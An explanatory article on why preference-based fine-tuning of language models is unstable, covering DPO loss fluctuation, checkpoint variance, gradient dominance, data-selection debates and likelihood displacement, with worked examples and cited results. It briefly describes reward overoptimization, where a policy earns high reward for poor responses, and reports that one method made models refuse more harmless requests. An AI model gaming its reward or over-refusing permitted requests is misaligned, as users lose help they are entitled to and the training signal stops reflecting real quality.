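# Why preference-based fine-tuning of language models can be unstable: loss fluctuation, variation across checkpoints and the choice of the best one

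## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what does a checkpoint save?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Numbers inside the network, called weights, determine those probabilities. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which is called pretraining. A pretrained model can continue a document fluently, but answering a request well is a different task, so developers use further stages of training to improve its answers.

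Preference tuning usually comes late in a model's training, and it can be erratic. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, often rises and falls from one step to the next. Copies of the model saved a few steps apart can get different scores on the same test. A developer choosing which copy to release needs to know how far to trust those differences.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

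Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers to example prompts. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this stage as standard practice in many pipelines. Developers then collect preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

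In an early and influential example from OpenAI, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors produced both kinds of data. Their demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts went into supervised fine-tuning. For about 33,000 other prompts, they ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so many pairs carry a label that a different person would have reversed.

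Developers can train a separate model on the pairs to predict the preferences and then apply reinforcement learning, or they can train the language model on the pairs directly.

### A learned reward model and reinforcement learning

A learned reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. Training fits it to the pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

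P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) - r(rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

The probability is one half when the two rewards are equal, and it approaches 1 as the chosen response's reward rises further above the other's.

In the reinforcement-learning stage the language model takes the name "policy". It generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This stage needs no new human labels; Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts alone. The quantity that the algorithm maximizes is

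expected reward - beta × KL(policy, reference policy)

The expectation is an average over prompts and over responses that the policy generates. The reference policy is a copy of the model used for comparison, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the log-probability of a response under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy, averaged over the policy's own responses, and it equals zero when the two distributions are the same. Beta is a constant that sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those in its training data, and a policy that moves too far from the reference can get high rewards for poor responses, a problem called overoptimization.

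Descriptions of this stage mostly feature two algorithms, PPO and GRPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization), which alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several passes of updates over those samples. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that pushing the ratio beyond a set range doesn't improve the objective. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which keeps the clipping but replaces PPO's value function, a second network that estimates the expected reward, with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

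Implementations also differ in how they handle the reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at every token, whereas *DeepSeekMath* puts a KL term into the loss. The reference policy normally stays fixed, but the iterative version of GRPO replaces it with the current policy at the start of each round, so the baseline for the KL term changes during training.

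### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating any responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. For a reward r, the best possible policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

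p_best(response) = p_ref(response) × exp(r / beta) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r = beta × [log p_best(response) - log p_ref(response)] + beta × log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two models can supply. Putting the policy under training in the place of the best policy gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

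L = -log sigmoid(m)

m = beta × [(log p(chosen) - log p_ref(chosen)) - (log p(rejected) - log p_ref(rejected))]

Here p(chosen) is the policy's probability for the whole chosen response, given the prompt, and p_ref(chosen) is the reference policy's probability for the same text. The terms for the rejected response are defined likewise. Logarithms are natural, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each inner bracket is therefore a response's gain in log-probability over the reference policy. The margin, m, is the chosen response's gain minus the rejected response's gain, all multiplied by beta.

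At the start of a typical run, the policy and the reference policy are identical, because the software makes the reference policy by freezing a copy of the policy when DPO begins. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes this setup for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both gains therefore start at zero, so m = 0 for every pair and every value of beta. Since sigmoid(0) = 1/2, the loss is -log(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693, which is the loss from guessing at random between the two responses. This starting loss is the same however good the model is. A first reading far from 0.693 suggests that the two models were not identical at the start.

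Suppose that after some training the chosen response's log-probability is 2 higher than under the reference policy, and the rejected response's is 3 lower. With beta = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss for that pair is 0.474. If the chosen response's log-probability had instead fallen by 3 and the rejected response's had risen by 2, the margin would be -0.5 and the loss 0.974. With beta = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the first set of changes gives a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079. Because the same change in the policy can produce such different losses, the loss curves of runs with different values of beta are not comparable.

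Beta plays the same role in DPO as in reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that a large beta keeps the policy close to the reference policy and a small one lets it deviate. He adds that most DPO work now uses preference labels from a strong model rather than from people. The difference that matters most for instability is that DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand, while PPO and GRPO train on responses that the changing policy keeps producing, so their training data change along with the model.

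The two routes can be combined. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) combines supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in a single pipeline, and Lambert lists several model families from 2025, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, that used DPO after supervised fine-tuning.

### Steps, seeds and checkpoints

At each training step, the software draws a minibatch (a small set of examples), computes the average loss on it and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would lower that loss. The learning rate scales the size of this change. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Rafailov and colleagues used minibatches of 64 and raised the learning rate gradually from zero to one millionth over the first 150 steps. One of their datasets held about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a preference pair, so one epoch at 64 pairs a step would take roughly 2,660 steps.

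Training software makes some choices at random. It shuffles the examples, switches off parts of the network during training in some models, and samples the model's responses in reinforcement learning. A random seed is the number that starts the random number generator behind these choices. Changing the seed while keeping the data, starting model and settings the same gives a second run of the same recipe.

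A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one step of training. Software often saves the optimizer's state with it so that an interrupted run can resume. A checkpoint doesn't record how good the model is, so someone has to load the weights, generate responses and score them to find out. The word sometimes also means the finished model at the end of a training stage, as in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, but questions about instability concern the copies saved during a single run.

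A training run usually saves many checkpoints. The DPO runs in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* saved one every 6 steps and ended at step 60, which makes ten. For supervised fine-tuning, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) saved one every 25 steps plus the last, for a total of 10, 11 or 31 per run. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), also on supervised fine-tuning, kept 16, one for each half epoch. Saving checkpoints is an easy way to protect a run against a crash. It also guards against training for too long, since nobody knows in advance at which step the model will be at its best.

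Developers usually deploy only one checkpoint, because users expect consistent behaviour and each additional model would need its own testing and hardware. How they choose it varies. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* reports its main results from the final checkpoint. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* scores all 16 checkpoints on a development set, which contains tasks set aside for such decisions, and runs the final test only on the one with the highest score.

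For preference-tuned models the score is often a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison response. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges and took the comparison responses from their largest supervised model, because it performed near the middle of the models they were testing. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and, for summaries of Reddit posts, compared against human-written summaries. Their DPO policy won about 61% of the time at its best setting, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Two win rates are comparable only if they use the same judge and the same comparison responses, because a win rate depends on both as well as on the model.

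### Four meanings of instability

Rafailov and colleagues called the reinforcement-learning pipeline "often unstable" and DPO "stable". Both terms are imprecise, because practitioners use "instability" for at least four different things.

| Term | What varies | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Step-to-step loss fluctuation | The training loss from one step to the next within a run | A teacher marks exam papers in piles of ten, and the average differs from pile to pile |
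| Checkpoint variance | The scores of checkpoints saved within one training run | A pianist records the same piece every evening, and Tuesday's recording is better than Wednesday's |
| Run-to-run variance | The scores of runs that differ only in their random seed | Two loaves from the same recipe and the same oven rise to different heights |
| Evaluation noise | The score of one checkpoint when the test prompts, the sampled responses or the judge's verdicts change | Two examiners give the same essay different marks |

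Loss fluctuation differs from the other forms of instability because the loss is computed on a different minibatch at each step, not on a fixed test. It can therefore jump even when the weights barely change. A smooth loss curve also does not guarantee that a judge will rate the outputs of neighbouring checkpoints equally well.

The other terms all concern scores, and a single comparison usually mixes them. Suppose the checkpoint at step 400 has a higher win rate than the one at step 500. The weights may have become worse, or the judge and the sampled responses may have happened to favour the earlier checkpoint. Scoring both checkpoints again with fresh prompts and responses helps to separate these explanations, because a gap caused by evaluation noise will tend to shrink or change sign, while a real difference between the models will tend to persist. Even a persistent gap comes from only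 one run. Because of run-to-run variance, step 400 might not beat step 500 under another seed, and checking this requires more training runs.

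## Why does the training loss jump from step to step?

Each step's loss comes from a different batch of preference pairs. The policy separates some pairs easily and gets others wrong, so the plotted loss would rise and fall even if the weights stayed fixed.

### Fluctuation with the model held still

Suppose a policy is frozen partway through a DPO run. Its margin is +2 on 75% of the training pairs and -2 on the other 25%, where it has shifted towards the rejected response. The loss is 0.127 for a pair with a margin of +2 and 2.127 for a pair with a margin of -2. The mean loss over the whole dataset is 0.75 × 0.127 + 0.25 × 2.127 = 0.627, and the standard deviation of the individual losses is 2 × sqrt(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.866.

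A random batch of 32 pairs contains 8 of the badly ranked ones on average, but the number varies by chance. With 6, the batch loss is 0.502, and with 10, it is 0.752. The standard deviation of the batch mean is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by the square root of the batch size, which gives 0.866 / sqrt(32) = 0.153. For a batch of 128 pairs, it is 0.077.

These fluctuations are large compared with the run's progress. A DPO run starts at a loss of 0.693, so the fall to 0.627 is only 0.066, less than half the standard deviation for batches of 32 pairs. About one batch in four would show a loss above the starting value, although the policy ranks three quarters of the pairs correctly. Averaging the losses from 100 separate batches of 32 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.015, which makes the fall visible, so developers usually plot a smoothed loss curve alongside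 the raw one.

The first reading has no such noise, because every pair starts with the same loss. The noise grows as the margins spread out, so it is normal for a curve to start smooth and then become jagged.

### Which pairs pull hardest

In a real run the weights do change, and the pairs in the batch determine how. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which tells the optimizer how to change them, has this form for one pair:

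gradient of L = -beta × sigmoid(-m) × [gradient of log p(chosen) - gradient of log p(rejected)]

The bracket gives the direction, and a step against this gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor beta × sigmoid(-m) is the pair's weight in the update. It is 0.119 × beta at a margin of +2, 0.5 × beta at zero and 0.881 × beta at -2. In the frozen example, a badly ranked pair's gradient would be 7.4 times as large as a well-ranked pair's if their brackets were equally large. The badly ranked quarter of the data would have 71% of the total weight.

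A large weight is useful when the label is right and the policy is wrong, because the policy has most to learn from such pairs. But a mislabelled pair can have the same negative margin, and the DPO formula then gives it the same weight. As the policy gets better at ranking responses, its margin on a mislabelled pair tends to become more negative, which increases the weight of the wrong label. Ambiguous pairs, whose responses are about equally good, tend to stay near a margin of zero, where each has about four times the weight of a pair at +2. Their labels are close to random, so they push the policy in inconsistent directions.

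A pair's weight in the gradient can never exceed beta, because a sigmoid never exceeds 1, but its loss can grow without limit. A pair with a margin of -10 has a loss of 10 and adds about 0.31 to the mean of a 32-pair batch, yet its weight is only 14% greater than that of a pair at -2. A large spike in the loss can therefore occur with a fairly ordinary update.

### Batch size, beta, response length and the second epoch

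If the pairs are independent draws, quadrupling the batch size halves the random variation in the average loss and the average gradient. Beta affects the spread of the individual losses. Doubling beta for the same frozen policy would change the margins to +4 and -4, raise the mean loss to 1.018 and double the standard deviation to 1.732. The effect is less predictable in an actual run, because a policy trained with a larger beta needs a smaller change in its log-probabilities to reach the same margin.

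Response length matters because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If the policy raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, the log-probability of a 300-token response rises by 3, which adds 0.3 to the margin at beta = 0.1. The same change adds only 0.03 to the margin for a 30-token response. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the size of the DPO gradient for one prompt that is proportional to both beta and the maximum response length. This limit allows long responses to produce larger gradients but does not show that they always do.

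The training loss also often drops abruptly when a second epoch begins. During the first epoch, the program computes each pair's loss before the policy has trained on that pair. By the start of the second, the policy has trained on every pair once and partly memorized them. If a typical pair then had a margin of 1, where a comparable unseen pair would have 0.5, the loss would fall from 0.474 to 0.313 at the boundary. This explanation is an inference from the order of training, not a measured result for preference data. Developers can check it by tracking the loss on held-out pairs, which should not drop abruptly at the boundary because the policy never trains on them.

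### When a few pairs dominate a batch

Uneven weights can concentrate an update in a small part of the batch. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) called this "gradient dominance". They measured each pair's gradient energy, the squared length of its gradient, while training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO for three epochs on safety preferences. As training went on, the 30% of pairs with the most energy in each batch accounted for a growing share of the batch's total, while the margin and ranking accuracy on validation pairs stalled or got worse.

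They also proved that if the well-ranked pairs have margins of at least m, the badly ranked pairs have margins of at most -m, and all the margins are equally sensitive to the weights, then each badly ranked pair has at least e^(2m) times the energy of a well-ranked one. In the frozen example m = 2, so the ratio is about 55 and the badly ranked quarter has 95% of the energy. Its share of the update can be different, because energy does not depend on the gradients' directions, and many small gradients that point the same way can outweigh a few large ones that partly cancel.

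CompassDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, adds two controls to DPO:

- Directional control starts after 30% of training. For a few pairs with strongly negative margins, it mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the opposite label. At a margin of -2, an equal mixture reduces the pull from 0.88 × beta to 0.38 × beta. The mixing weights can average at most 0.3 across a batch.
- Magnitude control finds the 70th percentile of the losses in the batch and moves the losses above it part of the way down to that level. It acts more strongly when more of the margins in the batch are negative or weak.

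CompassDPO could do worse than plain DPO when directional control started at the first step instead of after a delay, because early margins carry little information about which labels are wrong. After the delay, the method seems to adjust mostly suspect pairs. Of the 1,469 pairs it adjusted in one run, a separate reward model scored the rejected response higher in 1,328.

Liu and colleagues trained four models on about 27,000 safety pairs. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each model's response was safer than the dataset's chosen response. CompassDPO raised the win rate over plain DPO from 44.2% to 59.9% on Pythia, and from 69.2% to 84.0% on Llama-3-8B. Its lead over Dr.DPO, an earlier method for noisy preferences, was only 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points across the four models. Liu and colleagues report no spread across seeds for these win rates, so it isn't clear that this smaller lead would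 hold if the experiment were repeated. When they flipped 10% of the labels, plain DPO's win rate on Pythia rose by 0.8 points, which suggests that differences of about a point may be noise. With 30% flipped, DPO fell to 41.8% and CompassDPO to 55.1%.

The evidence that concentration itself causes the harm is weaker. The diagnostic plots compare three epochs of DPO with one epoch of CompassDPO, and they show CompassDPO's energy after the method has reduced the largest losses. Magnitude control alone did help more than directional control alone, which fits the explanation. But when the highest-loss contributions were removed completely, Llama-3.2-3B became slightly safer, scored lower on general benchmarks and refused more harmless requests. The model evidently learns something useful from some of those high-loss pairs.

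Liu and colleagues found that plain DPO tended to perform worse with larger batches, even though larger batches average out more noise. They suggest that large batches mix more conflicting pairs. Another possible reason is that larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, which can leave a model undertrained unless the learning rate is also adjusted.

### Prompts that produce useful updates

Large updates aren't necessarily bad. Guo and colleagues deliberately looked for prompts that produce them, using a measure called preference variance. To estimate it, they sampled five responses to a prompt, used a reward model to compute the probability that each response beats each of the others, and took the variance of those probabilities. If the responses are about equally good, every probability is close to one half and the variance is near zero. The variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 when every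 probability is 0 or 1.

A theorem on preference variance bounds the gradient for a prompt by a constant times the cube root of that prompt's variance. Low-variance prompts can therefore produce only small updates, while high-variance prompts may produce large ones. The simplest version uses the policy's own implied preferences, which are all one half at the start of a standard run. The bound is then zero, but every labelled pair has a weight of half of beta, so this version cannot describe fixed labelled pairs at the first step. The version that supports choosing data in advance uses an external reward model and adds error terms for the mismatch.

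Guo and colleagues tested this idea by training models with DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The loss fell fastest and furthest on the high-variance half. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations, the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 36.2% with the high-variance half, 33.6% with the random half and 32.9% with the low-variance half. These are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's tendency to prefer longer responses. For Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback dataset, the gap was much smaller, with 31.2% for the high-variance half and 31.0% for the random half.

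Another experiment used UltraFeedback's original preference labels. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The raw win rates were 37.0% and 36.4%, a difference of about five of the 805 test prompts. These results are better evidence that a tenth of the data did about as well as all of it than that it did better.

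These results are compatible with those of CompassDPO. Prompts with high preference variance have some responses that are clearly better than others, so their labels are more likely to be right. CompassDPO reduces the influence of pairs whose labels conflict with what the policy has learned. In both cases, the value of a large update depends on how reliable the label is.

### Drop the hard pairs, or train on them differently?

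Researchers disagree about what to do with hard pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend leaving them out. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half at random, trains a model on each half with DPO and uses each model to compute the loss on the other half. It ranks the pairs from easy to hard by their average loss over three such splits, discards the hardest and trains on the rest in that order. For UltraFeedback, it discards half of the data.

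Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable. Across 40 runs with different models and training subsets, policies learned to rank 300 held-out pairs correctly in a similar sequence. Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs mostly exceed the model's capacity and are not simply mislabelled. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset did not restore performance, so most of these labels cannot have been wrong. A minority could still be, since flipping all of them would also spoil the correct ones. The effect of model size supports their view better, as the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

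Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that hard pairs do harm under the DPO loss, where they can lower the probability of both responses. But they argue that the chosen responses in these pairs are still worth imitating. They count a pair as hard if a language model's ratings of its two responses differ by less than 0.5, which is true of 7,387 of the about 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. (The "margin" in their title is this rating gap, not the DPO margin.) Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the other pairs, starting with the largest rating gaps, and then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the hard pairs.

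Both groups tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, starting from a supervised model. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Experiments | Supervised model | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Selective DPO study | 6.2 | 18.2 | 24.9 | - |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MixDPO study | 3.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | Selective DPO study | 4.6 | 15.5 | 25.3 | - |
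| AlpacaEval 2, raw | MixDPO study | 10.2 | 16.8 | 30.4 | 36.7 |
| Arena-Hard | Selective DPO study | 3.3 | 15.9 | 24.1 | - |
| Arena-Hard | MixDPO study | 3.9 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 16.6 |

The two sets of experiments used different judges, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. MixDPO wins on AlpacaEval 2 but does worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It is also very sensitive to its threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, which sends about half of the data to supervised fine-tuning, reduced the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.7% to 2.6%. Selective DPO's gains on AlpacaEval 2 also need some caution, because Gao and colleagues chose the share of data to keep using results on that benchmark's prompts, though this doesn't affect their gain on Arena-Hard.

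Pang and colleagues tested this disagreement most directly, in an ablation. After the same DPO stage on the easier pairs, they continued with DPO on the hard pairs, stopped training, or switched to supervised fine-tuning. Switching gave the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. This supports keeping the chosen responses from the small group of pairs with nearly equal ratings. It does not show what to do with the much larger group that Selective DPO discards, because a pair can have a wide rating gap and still be hard for the model to learn.

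### A reference point that changes with every batch

In Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the same response can have a different loss and gradient in a different batch, even with the same weights. KTO trains on single responses labelled good or bad, and compares each response's log-probability gain over the reference policy, r, with a reference point, z0. This reference point is the KL divergence between the policy being trained and the reference policy, estimated from each batch. Training tries to raise sigmoid(beta × (r - z0)) for good responses and sigmoid(beta × (z0 - r)) for bad ones, so a change in z0 changes the loss. In DPO, the other pairs in a batch affect the average loss but not a given pair's own loss.

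In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) report that this method became unstable when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic responses in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. The rewards oscillated, the KL divergence suddenly spiked and the rewards on unsafe examples declined. They suspected that the instability came more from the way z0 enters the formula than from random error in estimating it. In their example, two good responses both have r = 10, but z0 is 5 for one and 10 for the other. With beta = 1, the gradient factor is 0.007 for the first response and 0.25 for the second, so the response from the batch with the larger divergence is pushed about 38 times as strongly, which they considered backwards.

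KTO-S, the proposed fix, adds z0 to r when r is positive and subtracts it when r is negative. In the same example, the response with the smaller divergence now gets the stronger push, although both factors fall below one millionth. The size of the problem depends heavily on beta. At beta = 0.1, the original factors would be almost equal, at 0.235 and 0.250.

In the training curves, KTO-S reduced the fluctuations in KL divergence and made the loss converge faster, but the final models scored about the same. On unsafe prompts, 5.5% of responses were toxic with KTO and 5.1% with KTO-S, compared with 50.5% before training. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the toxic shares were 8.7% and 8.5%, but KTO-S wrongly refused 4.1% of safe prompts, compared with 1.0% for KTO. Running supervised fine-tuning first also prevented the KL spike without any change to the KTO formula. These comparisons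 do not isolate the effect of z0, so the explanation for the instability remains a hypothesis.

### Reading a jagged loss curve

To estimate how much of the jaggedness comes from which pairs happen to be in each batch, a developer can record the loss of each pair as well as the batch average. The standard deviation of the individual losses, divided by the square root of the batch size, gives the expected fluctuation in the batch average. In the frozen example, two successive batches of 32 would typically differ by about 0.2 by chance, so a single jump of that size is not evidence of a change in the model. A difference of 0.1 between the averages of two successive blocks of 50 steps would be worth investigating, because it is more than three times the standard deviation that chance would produce in that difference.

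Even a sustained change in the loss can come from the data. Selective DPO presents its pairs from easy to hard, so its training loss could climb while the policy improves. Scoring several checkpoints on the same held-out pairs removes both this effect and the noise from drawing new batches, so any remaining change in the loss comes from the weights. Lowering the learning rate reduces that change, but the training loss still jumps because each batch contains different pairs.

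A jagged loss curve shows that the policy's margins vary widely across the data. The pairs with the highest losses are worth reading, since some may be mislabelled. The curve can't show whether one checkpoint writes better responses than the next, because the DPO loss only measures how the policy ranks pre-written responses.

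## How can the loss fall while the model gets worse?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability moves to other text, which may be better or worse.

### The same loss from opposite changes

Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of -50 under the reference policy and the rejected response has -52. After some training with beta = 0.1, these fall to -60 and -82. The changes are -10 and -30, so the margin is 0.1 × (-10 + 30) = 2 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127. Yet the chosen response is now e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely than before. A policy that raised the chosen response to -40 and lowered the rejected one to -62 would have the same loss.

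The factor of 22,000 is less alarming than it looks. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, and if this one has 100 tokens, the probability of each token fell by only about 10% on average. Whether the model got worse depends on what the policy writes instead, which the loss doesn't measure.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the loss evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset, so it constrains only their probabilities relative to one another. A policy that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.1 has the same loss as a policy that gives them 0.03 and 0.01, although the total probability of all other responses is 0.6 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The reinforcement-learning objective is stricter in principle, because its KL penalty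 averages over the responses that the policy generates.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the preference loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

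### The imbalance between the two gradients

In the gradient formula for the DPO loss, the two responses' log-probabilities have the same factor, beta × sigmoid(-m), with opposite signs. Since the derivative of log p is 1 / p, the gradients with respect to the probabilities themselves are

dL/dp(chosen) = -beta × sigmoid(-m) / p(chosen)

dL/dp(rejected) = beta × sigmoid(-m) / p(rejected)

The gradient for the rejected response is therefore p(chosen)/p(rejected) times as large as the gradient for the chosen one. In the worked example, this ratio starts at e^2, or about 7.4, and ends at e^22, or about 3.6 billion.

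Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) derive this ratio in *3D-Properties*. They also show that, for any beta below 1, the gradient for the chosen response shrinks towards zero and the gradient for the rejected response grows without limit as p(rejected) approaches zero while p(chosen) stays fixed. At beta = 0.1 and a large margin, each tenfold fall in p(rejected) reduces the chosen response's gradient by about 21% and multiplies the rejected response's gradient by about 7.9.

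The ratio shows how much the loss can still fall through tiny changes in the probability of a response that the policy almost never writes. Lowering the rejected response's log-probability from -82 to -92 would remove a negligible amount of probability, but it would raise the margin by 1, exactly as much as restoring the chosen response's from -60 to -50. The ratio does not mean that the rejected response supplies billions of times more of the weight update. The loss's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the token-level gradients from the two responses are on the same scale.

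### Why the chosen response falls as well

If the two responses had separate weights, DPO would always raise one and lower the other. In a language model they share weights, so pushing one down can drag the other with it. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate the effect of one small training step. Let g_c be the gradient of log p(chosen) with respect to the weights, and g_r the gradient of log p(rejected). In terms of log-probabilities, their result is

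change in log p(chosen) = k × (|g_c|² - g_c·g_r)

change in log p(rejected) = k × (g_c·g_r - |g_r|²)

Here k is the learning rate × beta × sigmoid(-m). The dot product g_c·g_r is large when the weight changes that raise one response's probability also raise the other's. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever this product exceeds |g_c|². If g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the chosen response's log-probability changes by -0.6k and the rejected one's by -2.4k. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 1.8k. The gap cannot shrink in such a step, because its change equals k × |g_c - g_r|².

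Jian and colleagues also claim that the chosen response never loses more raw probability than the rejected one, but their proof fails when the two gradients point in similar directions. With the numbers above, the chosen response would lose more if it were more than four times as likely as the rejected one.

Jian and colleagues call DPO highly sensitive to initialization because supervised fine-tuning determines both the starting probabilities and the starting gradients. They tracked the terms of the formula while training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The chosen responses became slightly more likely at first and then less likely as their term changed from positive to negative, which supports the formula. They deduce the sensitivity to initialization from the formula, since their main experiments compare training methods rather than different starting points for the same model.

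Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, so pairs of them should cause the most displacement. To test this, Razin and colleagues developed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the list of numbers that the model computes from the text so far to predict the next token. Adding up the embeddings at every position in a response gives one vector, S_c for the chosen response and S_r for the rejected one. The score is S_c·S_r - |S_c|², which has the same form as Jian and colleagues' condition for a fall.

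Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took a group of 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

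Training on other pairs also affects how likely a chosen response becomes. When Kim and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, as did another response with a similar meaning. When they took a step on many pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which let the update for one pair affect the responses in another.

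### Where the lost probability goes

Part of the lost probability can go to whatever was already most likely under the policy. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and one gradient step, made large for illustration, pushes down the rarest. The step lowers that token's logit by 0.99 and raises the other two by 0.70 and 0.29, in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are 0.783, 0.215 and 0.002. The rarest token loses only 0.008, but the most likely token gains 0.083, nearly all of it from the middle token.

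*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It becomes stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, as it usually is late in a DPO run. In the paper's experiments, the model's confidence in most responses fell much faster with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences in reinforcement learning.

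If the middle token were the chosen response's token at the same position, DPO would also push its probability up, which would counteract the squeeze. But once the two responses diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the loss pushes a rejected token's probability down without pushing any particular alternative up.

Jian and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from a model and trained it to prefer five correct ones to five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely response. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the response they had left out. They also proved that lost probability goes to the most likely response, but the proof assumes that all the remaining responses have almost no probability, which is unrealistic for long text.

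The probability can also go to a response with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trained models to answer with a single token whether they agreed with a statement. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO separately on each of ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before training and at its lowest point.

| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
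|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

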